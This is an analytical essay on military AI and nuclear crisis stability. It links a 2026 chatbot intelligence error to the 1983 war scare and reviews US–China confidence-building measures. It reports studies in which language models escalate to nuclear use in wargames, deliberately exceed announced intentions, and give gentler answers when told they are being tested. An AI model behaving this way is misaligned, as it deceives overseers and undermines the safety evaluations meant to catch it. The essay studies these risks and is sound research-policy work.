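In both cases weak evidence looked stronger by the time it reached people who could act on it, partly because of the form of the report. Producing a document in the standard format used to require a trained analyst to weigh the sources, so a commander who receives one assumes that this was done. Suppose, for illustration, that nine in ten sound findings once reached the standard format, but only one in ten unsound ones did. The odds that a finding was sound were then nine times higher if it appeared in that format. If AI lets an analyst write up nine in ten of both kinds, the format no longer indicates whether a finding is sound, although commanders may go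 on trusting it from habit.

KGB officers in London privately doubted the rumours they reported, so a superior who asked them in confidence could have learned of their doubts. The American analyst apparently believed the chatbot, so asking in confidence would have revealed no such doubts.

The error also had a different origin. Soviet leaders had told the KGB what to look for, and its officers reported signs of it. CNN does not report any of its sources saying that anyone ordered the analyst to find nuclear components, although they were an obvious worry in a war with Iran. A chatbot is also faster than RYaN's stations, which normally reported every two weeks. It can search, draw a conclusion and write it up in minutes, which leaves colleagues less time to object.

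The claim about the ship's cargo was easy to check because it concerned a physical fact and officials could compare it with the original intelligence. RYaN was meant to discover whether Western leaders intended to attack, and no document or photograph could have settled that. If a chatbot misjudged a rival's intentions in equally confident prose, officials might have nothing to check that judgment against.

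Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, observes that the mistake happened under direct human supervision. A person asked the question, accepted the answer and circulated the report. The officials who stopped the operation still deserve credit, and defenders of military AI can fairly say that the human check worked. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits an analyst with finding the error, but the CNN passage on Slashdot credits officials who "dug deeper", which suggests that the analyst missed the error and somebody else had to catch it.

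### The Pentagon's push for AI

The Pentagon's leaders were strongly encouraging the use of the tool, though nobody ordered the conclusion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released an AI Acceleration Strategy meant to create an "AI-first" force. According to Schuler, the strategy extends from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution", the steps between finding a target and destroying it. According to a memo announcing the strategy, which The Jerusalem Post quotes from CNN, all three million Pentagon personnel, military and civilian, would get access to leading AI models at every classification level.

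American intelligence agencies had been warier two years earlier, in May 2024. They thought people should treat the technology like a "crazy, drunk friend", according to Fortune's *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (2024).

Officials have a serious argument for moving faster. They expect China or another adversary to use AI to stay ahead in a war, and a staff that reads everything by hand might be too slow to defend itself. The Pentagon's AI principles require its systems to be traceable, reliable and governable, and make its personnel responsible for using judgment. But CNN found that different organisations use different tools and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying what the tools produce, a gap similar to the KGB's in 1983.

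### Language models in simulated crises

The ship case concerned a matter of fact, but researchers have mostly studied a different danger, that AI models might give aggressive advice. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models play the leaders of invented countries, and all five escalated. Violent or nuclear actions were rare, but most of the models took some. A 2025 study found similar results in twelve newer models, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

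In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) gave models longer games in which they could build a reputation and deceive each other. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Twelve of the games had a deadline.

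At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The table gives the results by model.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in which it reached tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
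| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 changed most under a deadline, reaching tactical nuclear use in every game, compared with only 17 per cent of games without one. It never deliberately chose all-out war, although some of Payne's footnotes suggest otherwise. An accident rule in the game occasionally replaced a player's move with a more violent one, and in two games this turned GPT-5.2's lesser nuclear moves into all-out war. Gemini chose all-out war once.

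A player who suffered an accident knew it was one, but the opponent saw only the act and had to guess the intention behind it. If American troops had boarded the ship, Chinese officials would likewise have seen the troops but not the chatbot's mistake.

Payne also found a form of mirror-imaging. Claude often went further than it had announced, and described this in its notes as a deliberate strategy. GPT-5.2, which preferred restraint, attributed it to "poor self-calibration". In another game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's habit of "crying wolf" might hide a real strike, but predicted only a nuclear threat. This was arguably a good forecast, because GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning and the accident rule turned it into a war, though Payne counts it as a failure of foresight.

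A larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found much lower rates of nuclear use. It tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by experts. The researchers varied the country the model advised and added sentences that raised the pressure, which produced 9,514 questions, and asked each one five times. In the 76 crisis scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, or the threat or use of either conventional or nuclear force. The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of their answers, but each recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent.

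Part of the gap between the two studies comes from what they count. Payne counts games, and Jensen and colleagues count single answers. An average game in Payne's tournament had about 16 turns and therefore about 31 choices. If each choice carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be

$$1-0.98^{31}\approx 0.47$$

A small risk in each answer can thus become a large one over a long crisis. The rest of the gap probably comes from the game's design. Payne's players competed for territory, every game had a winner, and in some scenarios a player was told that its opportunity might not come again.

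The inconsistency that Jensen and colleagues found may matter more to a real staff than the average level of aggression. The five answers to the same crisis question all agreed only 43 per cent of the time. On 24 per cent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officers could put the same question to the same model and receive opposite advice, and each might assume the model always gave that answer.

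The average rate of nuclear options also differed by country. It was 31 per cent when the models advised North Korea and about 10 per cent when they advised the United States. This could reflect real differences in policy or a stereotype from the training data, and the study was not designed to distinguish them. An analyst who used such a model to predict a rival's behaviour would also have difficulty telling whether the prediction reflected the rival's policy or a stereotype.

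### What simulated play can show about real staffs

Models may behave differently when told that they are being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 current models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The questions varied the chance of success, domestic support, civilian and military deaths, and economic cost. Half of the 12,800 trials included one sentence telling the model that this was a test of its alignment with human values. With that sentence, willingness fell for every model, and the average dropped from about 21 to 7.

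The warning also changed which factor most affected the models' answers. This was the chance of success for 17 of the 20 models without the warning, and civilian deaths for 12 of them with it. A defence ministry that ran an obvious safety test could therefore approve a model that gave quite different advice in daily use. Chupilkin does not conclude that the models were deceiving anyone, because the experiment did not measure motives.

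Simulations can reveal that a model's advice is unstable or changes sharply under a deadline, and a staff should know this before relying on the advice. Simulations are much weaker evidence of what the staff would then do. Officers have superiors and rules, can telephone others, and can refuse advice. They also know that a real war would kill them and their families. In Payne's games, the model could use weapons without human approval. Jensen and colleagues did not offer the option of asking for more information, and they had no human answers for comparison. In the nearest comparison, a 2024 study, Max Lamparth and colleagues found that models in a simulated crisis between the United States and China could be more aggressive than national security experts.

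The simulations also leave out the main problem of 1983, which was working out what was happening. Payne and Jensen and colleagues described the situation to their models and asked how to respond. Leonard Perroots, the American intelligence chief at Ramstein, had to piece the situation together from a few late intercepts. A model that never recommended force could still have misled him by writing a confident but false account of the Soviet alert.

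### When people trust a machine too much

Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, are more relevant to the ship. In a 1999 study, Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight task. Some had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out a problem, they often missed it. When the aid gave wrong advice, many followed it even though other instruments, which they knew to be reliable, contradicted it. Students without the aid did better at monitoring.

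In 2024 Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft, some with advice from AI. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew most. The finding fits Stanislav Petrov, an engineer who distrusted a warning system he knew was new. It is also a reason to worry about giving AI to three million people at once, since many of them will soon know a little about it.

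These studies tested students and members of the public, who may be more easily led than trained officers. But training can also increase trust in software. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory board found that the system was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust it.

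Checking intelligence also takes people. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that American forces missed a note saying one target was a school. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's early work on AI, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He added that targeting had declined as a career for two decades, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. If AI produces more reports and the number of experienced checkers stays the same, each report will get less attention from them.

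Most nuclear powers have said humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but this promise does not cover the information those humans receive. Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI in conventional sensors and intelligence systems may also give leaders "false confidence" in what they think they know. The promise would not cover the case of the ship, because the chatbot had no control over any weapon.

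### How AI could help a warning staff

AI might also have helped both sides in 1983. The US State Department considered the possible benefits when it commissioned *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), a study of AI and nuclear risk by the research organisation CNA. Three weaknesses of 1983 look like problems a language model could reduce.

RYaN had no settled way to recognise when many signs had one cause. A Soviet analyst with a good model could have given it NATO's exercise calendar and a list of alarming reports, and asked which reports the exercise would explain. The answer could have reduced ten apparent warnings to one and let the analyst concentrate on whatever the exercise did not explain. The danger is that a fluent model will find an innocent explanation for every report, as Stalin did with warnings of a German invasion in 1941.

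American agencies settled too quickly on a single explanation in 1984. An AI model can cheaply write the best case for each rival explanation every day, without any analyst having to risk a career to do it. However, it can write an equally fluent case for an explanation with no evidence. Its arguments may remind analysts of a possibility, but they are not a reason to consider that possibility more likely.

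The agencies also failed to connect the information they had, and never compared American and Soviet military movements in detail. A model with access to all the files could have begun that comparison in an afternoon. But secrecy rules, not slow reading, had kept much of this material apart, and AI does not change who may see a file. A wider search also finds more false connections along with more true ones, and combining open and secret sources was the step at which the chatbot went wrong in 2026.

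A staff could misread the results if everybody used the same model. If three headquarters had separately asked one chatbot about the ship and received the same answer, it would have looked like confirmation from three sources, but one flaw in the model could have produced all three answers. Repeating a question is still useful, because it takes little effort and conflicting answers are a warning that the model is unreliable on that point.

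Whether the help outweighs the risk depends on how AI changes two kinds of error. Let *p* be the chance that an attack is really coming, *h* the extra chance that AI gives a staff of detecting it, and *f* the extra chance of a false alarm that gets past human checks. If *M* is the harm from a missed attack and *F* the harm from a false alarm, AI is worth using when

$$p\,h\,M>(1-p)\,f\,F$$

Suppose that the chance of an attack is one in a thousand, and that AI raises detection by 30 percentage points and false alarms by only one. The inequality then holds only if a missed attack is more than 33 times as harmful as a false alarm. That may be true if a false alarm leads only to a wasted flight, but it is unlikely if a false alarm could lead a government to strike first, because either error could then result in nuclear war.

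This favours using AI to test alarms before using it to raise them. If it reduces false alarms without hiding real attacks, *f* is negative and there is no trade-off. For that to happen, analysts would have to open the original document behind every important claim, and commanders would have to give them time to do so before aircraft took off. Somebody would also have to measure the tool's errors on ordinary days as well as in crises, since nearly all days are ordinary. The American commands that use these tools do not yet share a standard for verifying the tools' output.

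## What could reassure a rival about military AI?

Even if American commands agreed on a standard for checking what their AI tools produce, Chinese officers could not watch them apply it. Americans know even less about how the Chinese armed forces use AI. Both countries are adding it to intelligence work, planning and weapons, and each has to guess whether the other is modernising or preparing to attack. NATO faced a similar difficulty in 1983, when it had no convincing way to show that Able Archer was only an exercise.

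### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as Lonergan recounts in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). The official talks then stopped, but Trump and Xi agreed to restart them when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

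When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. They also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House statement referred to "SI incidents", after Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while the Chinese State Council's referred to "AI incidents". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both statements and treats the terms as equivalent. They probably are, but an officer deciding whether a faulty targeting program warrants an alert would want to be sure.

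Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said on 10 November that he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump had been reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month. Afterwards Bessent described their agreement on military AI in two ways, both quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). One was that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the other was that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. The second promise is much weaker, since it would let a drone choose its own target in a small clash.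 According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how the pledge will work. Neither appears to have announced a separate November session of the new dialogue. The two presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

Lonergan classes these steps as confidence-building measures, voluntary arrangements without verification or enforcement that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* warns against asking for more at this stage. It rejects one analyst's hope that the talks will constrain Chinese AI development, and says it is too early even to expect agreed red lines on cyber operations or autonomous escalation.

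The United Nations has moved more slowly. In late 2025 the General Assembly passed a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command by a large majority, but the United States and Russia voted against it. Most of the diplomacy since then has concerned autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, reports broad support for limits on these weapons. But according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), talks in November 2026 produced only a weakened text after American and Russian opposition, and left open whether future rules would be binding. Whatever the UN does, Chinese and American commanders will for now learn about each other's AI mainly from bilateral talks and spying.

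### How AI differs from missiles

Satellites could count missile silos in 1983. Today they can find a large data centre by its buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, but a photograph does not show whether the computers inside are used to plan air strikes or to answer customers' questions, and the same model may do both. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) argues that the broad abilities of such models make it cheap to turn a civilian one to military use, so it is hard for a state to tell why a rival is building one.

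A limit on software is also easy to undo. When Soviet inspectors watched Americans burn out a Pershing II's rocket motors and crush the empty cases, they knew that replacing the missile would take a factory and a lot of time. A developer can train a model to refuse to select targets, demonstrate this to foreign visitors, and install an unrestricted version the same day. The visitors would need to repeatedly examine the exact copy in military use.

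Governments owned the missiles of 1983, but private companies build most of the leading AI models. A company's aims may differ from its government's, but a rival may not believe this. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research showing that Chinese military writers treated the work of Google DeepMind, a commercial laboratory, as an extension of American state power. An American assurance that covered only the Pentagon would therefore leave out much of what worries Beijing.

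AI also changes within months, whereas the Pershing II took years to develop and deploy. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) calls this obstacle real but often overstated, because armed forces adopt new technology slowly and an agreement only has to keep pace with what they adopt. This argument is convincing for nuclear command, where officers are reluctant to replace equipment. It is less convincing for intelligence work, since the Pentagon has set out to give three million people access to leading models, and an analyst can start using a new one in an afternoon.

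In other respects reassurance should be easier than it was in 1983. Trump and Xi had met three times in 2026 by the end of November, whereas Reagan and Andropov never met. Unofficial contacts are also frequent. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, from CISS at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes expert discussions on topics ranging from the meaning of technical terms to confidence-building measures. Much AI research is public, as are many of the methods companies use to test their models. Perry World House points out that negotiators can refer to public standards more easily than to secret weapons programmes.

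Diplomats can also copy procedures from the agreements of 1986 to 1989, such as fixed message formats and advance notice of exercises. But those agreements worked best for objects that inspectors could count.

### Signals that would cost an aggressor something

Researchers were discussing confidence-building measures for military AI by January 2021, when CNAS, a Washington research group, published *AI and International Stability*. The idea of applying the theory of costly signals to AI comes mainly from *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET sorted such signals into four kinds, according to when the sender incurs the cost. The table's last column adds a difficulty with each.

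| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | An example from CSET | Why it might not reassure a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models | An aggressor may think victory worth the loss of reputation |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Large investments in test facilities | An aggressor also wants AI that works |
| Instalment costs | Year after year | Accounting for the AI chips in data centres | An aggressor could keep other chips elsewhere |
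| Reducible costs | At the start, but it can earn the money back | Research into models that people can interpret | The research helps an aggressor too |

Spending money is not enough to reassure a rival if an aggressor would spend it too. A step is more reassuring if it would be ruinous for a government that plans to attack, even if it is easy for one that does not. This is compatible with the Toda Peace Institute's *Toward A 'Reassurance Spiral' in US-China Relations*, which recommends unilateral steps with few domestic drawbacks.

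In February 2026, Patell and Guest applied CSET's framework to a more extreme fear, that very powerful AI might let the United States overwhelm every rival, including nuclear ones. They doubt that this is technically possible, but a government that believed it was possible might go to war to prevent it. They identify two reasons why it would be hard to calm such a government with ordinary signals. The first is that a promise made today has to hold after AI has made the country that gave it far stronger and much more tempted to break it. The second is that leaders change. Biden, for example, gave his assurance about nuclear weapons two months before he left office.

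They also find, more hopefully, that reassurance need not be complete. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Chinese leaders see a 50 per cent chance that such dominance is possible, a 50 per cent chance that America would achieve it first, and a 40 per cent chance that America would then use it to destroy their state. The overall risk of destruction is then 10 per cent. If American restraint lowers the last figure to 20 per cent, the overall risk falls to 5 per cent, which might be low enough for them to wait. If they were certain that dominance was possible and that America would achieve it first, the same restraint would leave a 20 per cent risk, and waiting would look much riskier.

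### Five measures and the three tests

The tests that most attempts at reassurance failed before Able Archer 83 also apply to AI.

| Measure | Can the rival see it? | Would an aggressor avoid it? | Does it reach those who decide on war? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons, 2024 | The words, but not the practice | No | Yes; the leaders made it themselves |
| Notice of exercises that use AI | Yes, and it can compare the notice with what happens | Probably not | Yes, if it goes to military staffs |
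| Incident channel | Yes | Only if the alert gives up something useful | Uncertain |
| Shared test results | Only for the models that the owner selects | No | Experts first, leaders perhaps |
| Checks on chips and data centres | Yes, at declared sites | In part | Probably, through inspectors' reports |

The Biden–Xi statement can help ease the fear that a machine might start a war nobody had ordered. It is not a sign of peaceful intentions, because a government planning a nuclear attack would also want its own leaders to control the launch. Even human control is hard to prove, because neither side can see inside the other's command system. Perry World House also notes that governments have yet to formally renounce automated launch.

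Announcing exercises would prove little about intentions, but it would help the other side's staff trace many alarming reports to a single exercise. Deciding which exercises to announce would be difficult, because nearly all of them will soon use AI somewhere. The two governments could start with those in which AI proposes targets for long-range missiles, or steers unmanned ships and aircraft near the other side's forces.

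Test results would mostly reassure a rival about accidents. If Chinese engineers showed that a model rarely mistakes an airliner for a bomber, American officers could worry less about another Flight 007. But they would learn nothing about whether China meant to attack, because an aggressor needs accurate software too. The model might also behave differently in service, since Chupilkin found that models became less willing to start a war when told they were being tested. So far Bessent has spoken only of exchanging testing practices, which would reveal less than exchanging results.

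### An incident alert, step by step

American and Chinese security experts say that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, one government might have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked it (AsiaOne, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, 2026). The incident channel is meant for this kind of emergency.

An American program built to probe foreign networks could go further than its operators intended and enter one that carries Chinese nuclear orders. To the Chinese engineers who found it, the intrusion would look like the first move in an attack meant to stop China from retaliating.

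Before Washington can alert Beijing, the Americans have to notice what their program has done, which could take longer than the Chinese are willing to wait. Someone then needs the authority to admit it, even though doing so exposes a secret operation. The message has to reach an officer who understands it, and that officer has to reach the people advising Xi, who need a reason to believe it.

A plain apology would not reassure Chinese officers, because an attacker could send the same apology to buy time. The Americans could instead send instructions for finding and disabling the program. Chinese engineers could try them at once, and if they worked, an attacker would have given up its own weapon by sending them. The following example uses invented numbers and assumes that Chinese officers at first think an accident and an attack are equally likely.

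| What the Chinese receive | Chance if it was an accident | Chance if it was an attack | Belief in an accident afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| An apology | 0.6 | 0.5 | 55% |
| Instructions that stop the program | 0.5 | 0.05 | 91% |
| Nothing, when they expected instructions | 0.5 | 0.95 | 34% |

The last row shows a drawback of having a channel at all. Once both sides expect an honest government to send help, a government that stays silent looks guilty, even if the Americans are silent because they have not yet found the fault. An early message saying that they are still investigating would help a little, if the two sides had agreed in advance to treat such messages as normal. Even instructions that work are not final proof, since an attacker might sacrifice one program to protect another.

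The present arrangements fall far short of this. Public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). After the May summit, Fudan University scholars noted that the two countries' trade negotiators were doing most of the coordination for the AI talks because they already met often. That is a sensible way to keep a dialogue alive, but trade officials are the wrong people to handle an urgent alert about a nuclear command network. The channel would need duty officers around the clock, as the nuclear risk reduction centres have, and a direct link to the military channel that the two governments promised to improve.

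A channel between Washington and Beijing would also need regular use. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, want the two governments to form a habit of talking before an emergency. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing body with regular meetings and a narrow agenda. They draw on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which the two armed forces discuss safety at sea. But China stayed away from a meeting in December 2020. In August 2022 it cancelled the talks in protest at a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, and they did not resume until 2024. Beijing has treated contact as a favour it can withdraw when relations are bad, which is when an incident would be most dangerous.

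### Counting chips

Chips are the part of AI that inspectors could check most like missiles. Training a leading model takes many thousands of specialised chips, which few factories can make and which fill large buildings. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check how they are being used. Each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model it was training. The owner would keep a record of the whole training run, and inspectors would check whether the fingerprints from a sample of chips matched it.

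Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. If a fraction *q* of the chips at a site had taken part in undeclared training and the inspectors checked *n* chips at random, their chance of finding at least one of them would be

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If one chip in a hundred were breaking the rules, inspectors who checked a sample of 300 would find a violation about 95 per cent of the time. This holds only if the fingerprints are genuine and the inspectors know about the site. Sampling can't detect violations at a second data centre that the government has hidden, so inspectors would also need records of chip sales and some way of finding secret sites.

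An aggressor would find such checks harder to accept than a speech or a hotline, though they would leave some of the rival's questions unanswered. They could reveal a secret attempt to train a much stronger model, but not an army's use of an old, declared model to plan an invasion. Better training methods also let developers do more with the same chips, so a limit that seemed safe one year could be too loose the next.

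Politics is a further obstacle, because Washington also uses chip controls to hold back Chinese AI. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department again restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in other countries. In July 2025, after American legislators had proposed that exported chips be required to report their location, Chinese regulators summoned the chipmaker Nvidia to explain suspected "backdoors" in one of its products. Beijing would have reason to suspect that an inspection scheme was meant to enforce export controls or collect intelligence. Researchers are still developing verification methods, but neither government has accepted such checks on its own data centres.

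### Reasons for keeping a rival guessing

Some object that reassurance can give away secrets. A test report that shows how rarely a model misidentifies aircraft also shows which aircraft confuse it, and an enemy could paint its own accordingly. CSET acknowledges this tension between transparency and security. The arms control scholars Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think it explains why arms control agreements are rare, since inspections thorough enough to catch cheating may also help the other side plan an attack. Governments can reduce the risk by sharing their testing methods, or results for retired models, but a rival learns less from these.

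Others fear that a rival will exploit restraint. Patell and Guest answer that the United States would restrain itself for its own benefit, because even a war it won would be extremely damaging. Their argument is persuasive for limits on how a country uses AI. A peaceful government gives up little by promising not to attack nuclear command networks. Slowing down research is a much larger concession, and one that would be hard to reverse if the other side secretly carried on. Offers to talk can also look like weakness. When Washington proposed the AI dialogue, Chinese commentators wrote that the United States was afraid of losing the race, according to Asia Times.

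Ambiguity may also deter an attack, since Chinese commanders may be more cautious about invading Taiwan if they do not know how well American AI can find their ships. The same argument was used to justify the secret American probes of Soviet defences in 1981. In both cases, uncertainty about an opponent's strength can discourage an attack, but uncertainty about whether the opponent is about to strike gives a reason to attack first. The United States could in principle keep its capabilities secret while making its intentions clear. This is difficult with AI, because much of the evidence about intentions would come from opening the systems to inspection.

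### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed relying on threats instead of trust. In *Superintelligence Strategy* they argued that if one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start with spying and covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb data centres. Each state would know this and hold back. They called this arrangement "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and thought it already described relations between the great powers.

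The proposal is attractive because it does not require either side to believe the other's promises, and because data centres are large, fixed and easy to damage. A government that expected to lose its most expensive project might well prefer to negotiate. Hendrycks and a co-author later wrote that states cannot trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest object that this ignores the possibility of building such trust deliberately. They also place Hendrycks and his colleagues among those who think a preventive war over AI most likely. Other researchers think it much less likely.

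The comparison with nuclear deterrence fails because the timing differs. A state retaliates for a nuclear attack after it has happened, when there is little doubt that it has. Sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, so leaders would have to act on a judgment about what a secret project was about to achieve. Their intelligence services would look for signs such as a jump in a data centre's electricity use, tighter security at a laboratory, or well-known researchers who stop publishing. All of these also happen when a company is preparing an ordinary product. An agency ordered to watch for them could end up treating routine activity as a possible warning, as the KGB did when it had officers count lit windows in London.

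The preparations would themselves be alarming. To be ready to stop a training run, American agencies might plant hidden software in the Chinese power grid and recruit agents inside laboratories. Chinese engineers who found the software could not tell whether it was meant to shut down one data centre or to black out the country at the start of a war. Both sides would also have a reason to act early, because sabotage software is useless once the other side finds and removes it.

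For the same reason, a government cannot deter a rival by showing its means of sabotage, as it can by parading a missile. The rival would learn of them by accident, perhaps during a crisis. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang saw some of these dangers and wanted governments to explain in advance how they would escalate, to build data centres far from cities, and eventually to allow inspections. These precautions would make sabotage less likely to lead to war, but inspections would require access to data centres that neither government has yet granted.
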